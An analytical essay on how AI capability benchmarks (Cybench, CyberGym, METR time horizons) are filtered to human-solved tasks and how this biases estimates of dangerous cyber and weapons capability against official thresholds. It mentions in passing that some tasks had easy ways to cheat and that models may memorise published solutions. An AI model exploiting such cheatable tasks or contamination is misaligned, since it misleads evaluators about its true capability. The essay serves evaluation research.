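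The boundary also depended on how the researchers ran the models. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts and either a more flexible terminal or web search, its score rose to 20%, but it still solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. They also tested agents with *subtasks*, a series of questions that lead toward the flag. With these, the flexible terminal and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task that had taken the first human team 2 hours 3 minutes. The human teams had no such guidance, so their times aren't comparable with this result.

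A joint test by the US and UK AI safety institutes, which Zhang and colleagues cite, used an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, a different harness and up to 100 rounds. The model averaged 26.5% and solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes, up from the earlier apparent limit of 11 minutes. The figures don't show how much of that increase came from the model rather than the extra rounds.

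All these models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger on other tests such as SWE-bench Verified. The 11-minute boundary therefore does not indicate what current systems can do.

Later scores also need more care, because Zhang and colleagues favoured competitions with complete published solutions. This helped them confirm that the tasks work, but it meant that many of the answers were on the internet from the start. Nearly all of the successful runs in 2024 by models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet involved challenges released after the model's training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran to April 2024, after the organisers had released all of the challenges, so it may have included their solutions. The training data of any model trained since then may include both these solutions and the scripts that come with Cybench. If such a model solves a task that took the first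 team six hours, the result is weaker evidence of skill than it would be for a model whose training data ended before the organisers released the challenge.

### What a weekend leaves out

A challenge's first solve time cannot exceed the length of the event. GlacierCTF 2023 lasted 48 hours according to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, and both SekaiCTF events and HKCert 2022 lasted as long. Competitors have even less time to solve a challenge released on the second day.

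This limit removes the hardest challenges and also makes some of those that remain look easier than they are. Suppose the first solve of a challenge would take the whole field of teams ten days on average, with the exponential distribution used above. The chance that some team solves it within 48 hours is 18%. If one does, the recorded time averages 23 hours, less than a tenth of the true average. A builder who sees only the recorded time can't distinguish this challenge from one that the field would reliably solve in a day.

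Benchmark builders could keep the unsolved challenges instead of dropping them. Organisers usually have a solution to their own challenge, so a builder could confirm that it works, include the task and record its first solve time as "more than 48 hours". The task would then count toward the score even though its exact place on the scale is unknown. Statisticians treat recovery times the same way when a medical study ends before every patient has recovered.

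An unsolved challenge may be easier than some that were solved. In the toy model, a challenge with an expected first solve time of 16 hours has a 5% chance of going unsolved for 48 hours, so an unsolved challenge might be easier than Robust CBC. A challenge might also go unsolved because few teams tried it or because the copy at the event was broken.

Competition challenges also differ from real targets in ways that longer events wouldn't change. Zhang and colleagues note that the challenges usually involve a few files of tens to hundreds of lines, while real systems can have thousands of files. Each challenge also contains a weakness planted on purpose. Competitors know that it exists and that the organisers expect someone to find it within the weekend, so they can keep looking when an attacker facing ordinary software might reasonably give up. AI agents attempting the tasks have the same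 advantage. A high score on Cybench is therefore good evidence that a system can find a planted flaw in a small program, but weaker evidence that it could search a large program that may have no flaw to find.

### When a machine makes the first discovery

Benchmarks built from known flaws in real software avoid both the weekend limit and the planted weakness. *CyberGym* (2025) uses flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google launched in 2016. OSS-Fuzz runs programs on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any cause an error, a method called *fuzzing*. It also uses *sanitizers*, tools that detect when a program misuses its memory.

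When OSS-Fuzz finds a flaw, it produces an input that triggers it, known as a proof of concept, and reports the flaw to the developers. It then keeps checking the project to confirm the fix. By 2025, it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects.

The proof of concept serves as a reference solution. It shows that the flaw is real and that at least one input triggers it, and the sanitizer detects success without relying on anyone's judgement. Unlike in Cybench, no person needs to have found the flaw, so a mistake that programmers overlooked for years can enter the benchmark if a fuzzer triggers it. Humans still affect the selection, because *CyberGym* uses flaws that developers have patched.

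A filter based on machine success can also bias a score. By the covariance formula, the direction depends on whether models struggle with the same flaws as fuzzers, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Suppose a program reaches a faulty line only if its input contains a specific eight-byte value. A random guess has about a one in 18 quintillion chance of matching it, but anyone who reads the code can copy the value. Practical fuzzers can get past some of these obstacles. Where they fail, the filter would remove flaws that a model might find easily, and the benchmark score would be too low.

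The score could also be too high. Some flaws appear only after a long sequence of steps, and both fuzzers and models may miss those. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare how models perform on flaws that fuzzers found with how they perform on flaws that human reviewers found and fuzzers missed.

When a machine is the first solver, there is also no human solve time for grading the difficulty of the tasks. *CyberGym* can show that one system reproduces more flaws than another, but not that a system can solve what takes a strong team two hours. Builders could record how long the fuzzers ran before finding each flaw, but that would measure difficulty for a fuzzer, which may have little to do with difficulty for a person or a language model.

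The restriction to one kind of flaw is easier to assess. *CyberGym* covers only memory errors that sanitizers can detect in C and C++ programs. It could not include MOTP, because exploiting MOTP's login code causes no memory error. It would probably exclude most of Cybench's web and cryptography tasks for similar reasons. Adding thousands more flaws from OSS-Fuzz wouldn't add tasks of these kinds.

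*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a later benchmark, draws on the same service and has the same restriction, but it makes newer tasks easier to add. ARVO, the existing collection of packaged OSS-Fuzz flaws, isn't updated regularly, so the builders wrote software that sets up tasks directly from OSS-Fuzz's records. They can therefore test a model on flaws that became public after its training data ended, which reduces the risk that it was trained on the answer. Covering other kinds of attack would require a different way to detect success, since a sanitizer doesn't detect when a website gives access to an unauthorized user.

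## What happens when testers must succeed before a task counts?

First solve times in Cybench come from the fastest of many competing teams. METR instead pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, and uses their times to express an AI system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR considers whether people succeeded both when it decides whether to include a task and when it calculates the task's length. That calculation can make a valid task look shorter than it is, which makes the models that solve it look less capable.

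### From success rates to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research tasks of eight hours each. They also wrote 66 very short tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model:

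$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the predicted chance of success is 50%. The formula resembles the Rasch model described earlier, except that human time fixes each task's difficulty in advance.

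With natural logarithms, the same formula gives odds of success of $(h/t)^\beta$. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. A ratio of five corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. A model with that slope and a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and never on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

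The fit depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $t$. If every task's rated length is 30% too short, every model's horizon will be too, but the time it takes horizons to double won't change. Rating errors do distort the trend if their percentage size varies with task length.

### Which human attempts count

METR's rule for including tasks is looser than the one for ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 suite could include a task even if the only person known to have completed it was a staff member who wasn't timed. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR explains that a researcher estimates a task's length if no baseliner attempted it or if none succeeded. A task that every baseliner failed can therefore stay in the suite, which reduces truncation. The 2025 suite had 21 tasks with estimated lengths, all from HCAST.

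METR applies a stricter rule to measured task lengths, ignoring failed baselines and taking the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times from successful ones. On HCAST, human testers and models must reach the same target score to succeed.

In HCAST and RE-Bench, which contain the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human baseline attempts succeeded (51%). On the very short tasks, which take seconds, 236 of 249 did (95%), so requiring success has little effect on them.

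METR avoids this problem with RE-Bench. It rates every task at eight hours and sets the passing score at the average score people reached in runs of seven to nine hours. That average includes weak results, so slow workers aren't excluded. This method only works for tasks with a graded score, such as making a program run faster, and not for pass-or-fail tasks such as fixing a bug.

### How discarding failures shortens a rating

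Suppose that the time people need for a task has a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The median is $m$, the standard deviation of the logarithm is $s$, and everyone stops after $c$ hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is then

$$m \exp\!\left(-s\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}\right), \qquad z = \frac{\ln c - \ln m}{s},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. $\Phi(z)$ is also the share of people who finish.

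For a task with a median of 10 hours, a spread $s$ of 0.7 and a time limit of 8 hours, 37% of people finish. Their geometric mean time is 4.9 hours, less than half the median. The failure rate by itself shows that this rating is too low, because if fewer than half the people finish within 8 hours, the median must be longer than that.

The table uses the same spread and limit for tasks of other lengths. The last column shows the chance that three independent testers all fail, in which case METR would have no measured time for the task.

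| Median time | Share who finish | Rating from successes | Chance that three testers all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours | Under 1% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 3.3 hours | Under 1% |
| 10 hours | 37% | 4.9 hours | 24% |
| 20 hours | 10% | 5.8 hours | 74% |
| 40 hours | 1% | 6.3 hours | 97% |

The ratings are slightly too short for tasks that nearly everyone finishes and far too short for long ones. No rating can exceed the eight-hour limit. If a model's true horizon rose from 10 to 20 hours, its measured horizon would rise by only 17%.

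METR did not impose one eight-hour limit on everyone, and some of its tasks are rated at up to 30 hours, so the example exaggerates the effect on the longest tasks. But the spread of 0.7 is realistic, since METR estimated a spread of 0.78 among successful attempts at the same task. The true spread is probably larger, because the slowest people are more likely to fail and be left out of that estimate.

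### When a failed attempt should count

Many baseliners seem to have failed because they lacked expertise or because the pay scheme rewarded giving up. This may justify discarding their failures, depending on what the rating is supposed to measure.

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, after 3 and 5 hours, and two give up, after 2 and 6 hours. The successful times have an arithmetic mean of 4 hours and a geometric mean of 3.9 hours.

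If the two who gave up were as capable as the others and stopped too soon, the average is too low. If everyone has the same constant chance of finishing in the next hour, and their decision to stop doesn't depend on how close they are to an answer, the standard estimate of the average time is the total time worked divided by the number of successes, which is 16 hours divided by 2, or 8 hours.

But if the two who gave up lacked necessary knowledge, more time might not have helped. METR wants to know how long the task takes a skilled person with that knowledge, so in that case 4 hours is a reasonable answer and 8 hours is too long. Discarding failures is a crude way to exclude testers who lack the expertise.

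Baseliners probably failed for both reasons, and a single failure rarely shows which one applied. METR could learn more by asking people why they stopped, or by paying some of them to continue.

### How much the failures change the results

Accounting for testers' failed attempts seems to raise estimates of individual models' horizons but have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, found that including these failures raised horizons by 28 to 47% and changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is a single reanalysis, and an AI system wrote nearly all of its code, so others need to check it.

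METR's January 2026 estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes. A rise of 28 to 47% would bring it to 274 to 315 minutes, still well inside METR's 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes. But ignoring failures shifts the estimate in one direction, whereas the interval describes uncertainty in both.

The rise is smaller than the doubling in the four-person example, as we would expect if some failures came from missing expertise, or if people who gave up usually did so early.

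The trend barely moved, which is harder to explain because the table suggests that the shortening should be worst for long tasks and so lower the strongest models' estimated horizons most. If a task's rating rose only eightfold when its true length rose tenfold, the logarithm of the horizon would appear to grow 10% more slowly than it does, and a reported doubling time of 4 months would really be 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler probably found so little change partly because many of the longest tasks have estimated lengths, which discarding failures does not directly affect.

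ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that can't be checked with the published data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, those tasks would be rated too short compared with the others. That would compress the scale in the same way and make progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### Comparing models with the testers' own reliability

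METR's baseliners also succeed less often on longer tasks, so their failures can also be used to find the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a curve to the human results and finds where each model's curve crosses it. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The post uses the faster trend to suggest that models will match human reliability at all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

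Much of this difference could come from the geometry of the curves. Suppose the human curve has slope $\beta_H$ and a model's curve has a steeper slope $\beta_M$. If both slopes and the human horizon stay fixed, the length $t^*$ at which the curves cross is proportional to

$$h^{\,\beta_M/(\beta_M-\beta_H)},$$

where $h$ is the model's 50% horizon. If the human slope is half the model's, the exponent is 2, so every doubling of the model's horizon quadruples the crossing point. To turn a doubling time of 6.8 months into 1.9 months, the human slope only has to be about 72% of the model's. The crossing point would then move much faster than the horizon even though the models had improved no more than METR reported.

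The crossing point is still useful because people don't finish every long task either, and a fixed 50% threshold doesn't account for this. But the crossing point depends heavily on the slope of the human curve. If the pay scheme led people to abandon long tasks that they could have finished, the human curve falls too steeply and the models appear to overtake people too early.

### Whose hours are they?

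Who is timed can matter more than how their failures are treated. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on issues from METR's own code than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Contractors' times are therefore the better unit for this measure.

METR therefore warns that its ratings probably overestimate how long a task takes a professional who already knows the context. If the gap of 5 to 18 times applied to every task, one rated at 12 hours would take such a professional between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. The gap should be smaller for most of METR's tasks, because METR designs them to be self-contained. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that missing context is only one of the ways benchmark tasks may differ from real work.

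Relying on people's estimates of how long tasks take can change how fast AI time horizons appear to grow, as well as how long they appear to be. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified using the annotators' time estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the annotators may have underestimated the time a contractor would need by more on the easier tasks than on the harder ones.

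This error would stretch the scale, so progress would look too fast. But for it to explain the whole difference, a tenfold increase in contractors' time would have to appear as roughly a hundredfold increase in the annotators' estimates. That distortion is so large that other differences between the benchmarks probably contributed. For example, models may have memorised some of SWE-bench's fixes.

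### Long tasks without measured times

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed METR's quality checks and removing 15 others. It also revised 53 tasks. Most of the revised or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring programs or easy ways to cheat, so METR had not caught these problems by confirming that a person could complete the tasks.

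The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for 6 of the original 14, but it had measured only 5 of the 31 and estimated the other 26. Discarding failed baselines can therefore directly shorten at most 5 of the 31 ratings, though it may affect the others if researchers use successful baselines to guide their estimates.

Cost helps explain the shortage. In a reply to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Thomas Kwa wrote that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks it could while keeping acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create from scratch. Baselines for long tasks are also expensive, and METR might pay several people and still have no time from a successful attempt, as the table of invented tasks above illustrates.

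The new suite changed the horizons of old and new models in opposite directions.

| Model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR attributed the change mainly to the choice of tasks, for which it had no rigid criteria. The new doubling time since 2023 is barely within the old 95% interval. Changing which tasks passed METR's checks changed this doubling time by about 20%, at least twice as much as ErnestScribbler's treatment of failed attempts did.

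These figures also include an error in METR's curve fitting. When METR corrected it in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

### How far off are the estimates?

Using tasks that had both a successful baseline and an earlier estimate by a researcher, METR calculated that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. For a single baseline, the corresponding factor is about three. METR's figures imply that with three successful baselines, 80% of ratings would be within a factor of about 1.8.

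The comparison uses only tasks that at least one baseliner completed, so it provides no direct evidence about estimates for tasks that nobody completed. On long tasks, the times from successful attempts may also be too short, which could make an accurate estimate look too high.

Even if estimates of task length are right on average, noise can inflate the horizons of strong models. For example, a suite might have 90 tasks that really take 4 hours and 10 that really take 16. If researchers estimate 80% of each group correctly, rate 10% four times too long and 10% four times too short, they will rate 17 tasks at 16 hours, but 9 of those really take 4 hours.

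Suppose a model solves every 4-hour task and no 16-hour task. It will pass 9 of the 17 tasks with a 16-hour rating, or 53%. Its fitted horizon will be about 16 hours, even though it can't solve any task that really takes that long. This happens because short tasks are more common than long ones, so more tasks enter the 16-hour group by mistake than leave it.

METR tried to estimate the size of this effect in two ways. Capping all ratings at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also added more noise to the ratings and used the resulting change in horizons to guess what the horizons would be with no noise. That suggested a reduction of about 30% for the strongest models, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

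This correction works in the opposite direction from the one for failed baselines. If we raise a horizon by 28 to 47% and then lower it by 30%, the result is between 10% below and 3% above the original. Combining the two this way is crude, because they come from different analyses and the noise correction applies mainly to models near the top of the suite. But it means we can't infer from the discarded failures alone that METR's published horizons are too low.

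### A model at the edge of the suite

The long tasks only loosely constrain the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, after correcting the error in its curve fitting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses.

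A few tasks can change this estimate a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did so well on RE-Bench. METR thought those successes were legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks.

Results on easy tasks also affect the estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The added successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% earlier. Short tasks help determine the horizon because there are so few long tasks that the model fails.

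METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, which shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the suite. This method treats the human time ratings as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty about them widened the intervals by 14%. Even the wider intervals don't account for tasks that were too long or too hard to be included in the suite.

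Nguyen and Fithian also found that task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons grow more easily in that range than at some other lengths. On METR's January figures, about three-quarters of the doublings between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place below 30 minutes. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't mean that models are making steady progress in solving harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons, especially as suites expand to longer tasks.

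### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

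The reported horizons of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, are now about a human work week and double about every 3.6 months. These figures are best treated as approximate because they come third-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

METR's previous suite had no task over 30 hours, so a horizon of one work week, about 40 hours, must depend on the new tasks or on extending the curve beyond the data. If the new tasks' lengths are estimates, errors that the researchers share will affect the horizon, and adding more tasks won't remove them.

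A shared error that affects only the longest tasks also changes the recent trend. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra appeared about seven months later. Going from 12 to 40 hours in that time implies a doubling about every 4 months. If the tasks rated at 40 hours really take 20, the doubling time is about 9.5 months, and if they really take 80, it is about 2.6 months. This comparison mixes two suites, so it shows only roughly how sensitive the recent trend could be.

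Although the lengths are estimates, people may still have completed the tasks. If METR's staff completed each one without being timed, that is evidence that the tasks are feasible, and only their lengths are in doubt. If nobody completed some of them, those tasks may contain faults that no model can overcome, which would lower the measured horizons. METR could reduce that risk by running reference solutions. It could also check the lengths by timing a few people on parts of a task, although those times may not add up to the time for the whole task.

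The update's open-ended tasks use people as judges. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The second result is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison with people. The first would be more informative if people given the same instructions and time had produced designs that METR's staff found useful.

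## Does the filter make dangerous capability look larger or smaller?

Keeping only tasks that humans have solved can make a system look either more or less dangerous than it is. A system that solves some of the tasks can look more dangerous, because the hardest tasks are missing and because a real target, unlike a benchmark task, may have no solution. If a system solves every task, its capability can be underestimated because the suite contains nothing harder. Both errors matter because developers run these tests largely to find out whether a pass or a failure lets them rule out a dangerous capability.

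### Targets that may have no way in

Cybench's planted flaws can make attacks look much easier than they are on ordinary software, which may have no flaws to find. Suppose one ordinary program in ten has a flaw that an agent could find, and an hour of searching has a 30% chance of finding it. In an hour, the agent would succeed 30% of the time on a benchmark where every program has such a flaw, but only 3% of the time on ordinary programs.

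The gap grows as the search goes on. After three hours without success on a benchmark program, an agent still has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in the next hour. On an ordinary program, three fruitless hours lower the chance that there is a findable flaw from 10% to 3.7%, so the agent has only about a 1% chance of finding one in the next hour. Knowing that a solution exists gives an agent a strong reason to persist, but it is unclear how much this raises scores, because computing time is cheap and an agent might persist anyway. Benchmark builders could measure the effect by mixing in programs with no known flaw and giving agents the same instructions for all of them.

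The effect also depends on the attacker. For a criminal group that will break into any company it can, the benchmark makes each break-in look about ten times cheaper than it is. A group that wants to break into one particular company has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, however long it searches.

The filter affects estimates for ordinary work less, because people at work mostly attempt tasks that they and their employers expect them to complete, as METR's researchers observed in a passage quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. A suite of solvable tasks is therefore more like a programmer's job than an attacker's search.

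### Solvable tasks and easily scored tasks

Witkin argues that METR's time horizons overstate what models can do, but many of his reasons concern scoring and realism rather than solvability. Kwa and colleagues themselves listed five ways their tasks differ from real work: a program scores the result, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it. They also rated all tasks of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors. No model in their study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

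METR confirmed that a person could complete every task, including the messy ones, so impossible tasks probably don't explain those low scores. The 30% figure comes from models released in early 2025 or before, so it doesn't describe current systems.

The table gives an example of each combination of solvability and ease of scoring.

| | A program can score the result | People must judge the result |
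|---|---|---|
| People have solved it | A hacking challenge with a flag | A research plan that experts found useful |
| Nobody has solved it | An undiscovered flaw that crashes a program | A new kind of attack plan |

Dropping the known-solution filter would let a benchmark include tasks that nobody has solved, but automatic scoring would still exclude tasks that people must judge, so most of Witkin's objections would remain. Those objections are serious for hacking tests because a defended network has people who respond to attacks, and one careless step can alert them.

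The filter does contribute to another of Witkin's objections, contamination. A task with a known solution may have a published one, and about 34% of HCAST's tasks do. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of these, eleven contained only tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained only public tasks without public solutions.

Witkin also argues that METR encouraged testers to work slowly by paying them by the hour, which would make tasks look longer. METR paid a bonus for speed, but only to the fastest tester on each task. Ignoring failed attempts, as METR does, makes tasks look shorter, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

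The benchmark can still show large differences between models, so Witkin goes too far in saying that it supports no meaningful conclusions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's horizons as about two seconds for GPT-2 and about three hours for GPT-5, a 5,400-fold difference. The largest gap that METR found between its contractors and its maintainers was 18-fold. If GPT-5's horizon were too long by that factor, it would still be 300 times GPT-2's. Errors of this size matter much more for deciding whether a system has crossed a particular threshold.

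### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Time horizons estimated from benchmarks are also much longer than those based on companies' records of their own work. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared the two at an 80% success rate. Models completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam extrapolated the benchmark estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measuring them directly.

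Researchers inside a company don't check that a task is solvable before giving it to a model. Naam therefore raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks and faulty tools. The size of this correction matters because a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The table uses the typical slope of METR's curves, which makes an 80% horizon a fifth of a 50% horizon.

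| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the others to reach 80% overall | How many times too short the 80% horizon is |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 94% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 100% | No task length reaches 80% |

If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible and nobody corrected for it, the estimated horizon would be a fifth of what it should be. Naam reports that uncertainty about his correction has little effect on any of his main conclusions. But he describes a correction only for OpenAI, so impossible tasks may account for part of Google's 41-fold gap.

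Another part of the gap comes from whose time the researchers count. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses to set task lengths. Dividing OpenAI's 33-fold gap by ten leaves a factor of 3.3. Naam adds that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, which could explain the rest. His comparison can't separate this effect from errors in the extrapolation.

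Benchmarks probably overstate how well models handle a company's everyday research, though selecting solvable tasks may explain only a modest part of the overstatement. The comparison also covers AI research, not attacks. A company needs most of its delegated tasks to succeed, but an attacker may be content with one success in twenty attempts, so an 80% horizon could be too strict a measure of danger.

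### Skills that the testers lack

A filtered suite can make a system look less dangerous if the system's strengths differ from the testers' strengths. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs hacking tests on new models, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard.

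For example, a flaw might appear only when someone traces a value through 300 files. A tester with one day gives up, so the builder drops the task. A system that can read all 300 files in an hour might find the flaw, but finding it wouldn't raise its score. The tasks on which AI has the largest advantage over people are among the most likely to be missing from the benchmark.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, because measuring it requires results on tasks that testers failed. By the covariance formula, the filter lowers a system's score only if the system does better on the removed tasks than on the kept ones. But the filter can hide a dangerous skill even when it raises the score. If a system solves 90% of the kept tasks and 20% of the removed ones, the filter inflates its score, yet the removed tasks it solves may include the attacks that worry the developer most.

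### What the official thresholds require

Some official thresholds concern things that nobody has done before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The first is to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is to work out a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, when the user has specified only a broad goal.

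OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also includes zero-day exploits in its definition of the High level, one below Critical. A model reaches High if it can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The Critical level requires the model to do this across many systems without human help.

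Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). A system meets CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

CB-2 requires a system that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons of this kind. Lack of that expertise is now the main obstacle to developing them. With such a system, a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to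 COVID-19 or worse.

| Threshold | What has to be new | What a suite of solved tasks can test |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, through zero-day exploits | The flaw | Whether the model finds flaws that people have since found |
| Critical, through novel strategies | The plan of attack | Whether the model can carry out known kinds of attack |
| CB-1 | Nothing | Whether the model knows the steps and can correct mistakes |
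| CB-2 | The weapon | Whether the model has some of the specialists' skills |

A threshold that requires novelty doesn't necessarily require superhuman ability, since human experts regularly find new flaws. A benchmark builder can test for this ability using known flaws, by giving a model software from before a flaw was discovered, as long as the model's training data also ends before the discovery. If the model finds many such flaws in hardened systems and turns them into working exploits, this is good evidence that it meets the first definition of Critical, even though every task has a known solution. The filter excludes only the flaws that people still haven't found.

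A novel strategy is harder to test this way. A builder can check whether a model reinvents a strategy that people devised after its training ended, but a different strategy might work just as well. The environment would have to accept any successful attack, including one the builder had never considered.

The filter causes little difficulty for CB-1, because the knowledge and methods already exist. But a score doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice, who may misunderstand good advice or make mistakes in the laboratory. A trial comparing novices with and without the model would measure that more directly.

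For CB-2, it matters who the testers are. If the people with recent PhDs on the well-resourced team can solve a task, solving it doesn't show that a model can replace the specialist they lack. A benchmark builder would need tasks that only the specialists can solve, and there are perhaps a few hundred of them in the world. Even then, success on tasks the specialists had already solved wouldn't show whether the model could design something new.

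Anthropic changed its wording for novel weapons in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold previously covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Replacing a specialist is a more specific ability than helping a team, so it may be easier to test. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only it. For instance, a model might speed up a team that already has a specialist, even if it couldn't replace one.

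### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

If a system can't do what ordinary experts can, it probably can't do something much harder in the same field. Someone who can break into hardened systems should be able to solve a hacking challenge that good students solve in an hour. The known-solution filter strengthens this inference because a developer can't blame the failure on an impossible task.

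Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its system has a dangerous capability. The table shows how a test would change that estimate in three cases.

| Test | Chance of passing with the capability | Chance of passing without it | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for systems without the capability | 95% | 10% | 1% | 70% |
| The same test, but 30% of evaluations are botched | 67% | 7% | 8% | 70% |
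| Easy for nearly all current systems | 95% | 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the first case, a failure nearly rules out the capability. A pass makes the capability more likely but still leaves a 30% chance that the system lacks it. In the second case, the developer sometimes runs the system badly, for example with too little time or the wrong tools, and it then fails regardless of its ability. A failure is therefore much weaker evidence that the system lacks the capability.

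The test in the third case is saturated. The developer expected the system to pass, so a pass only raises the estimate from 20% to 21%. Passing a saturated test therefore doesn't show that a system is dangerous, but the developer has lost the failures that used to show it was safe. The developer can now rule out the capability only if the other evidence is enough by itself.

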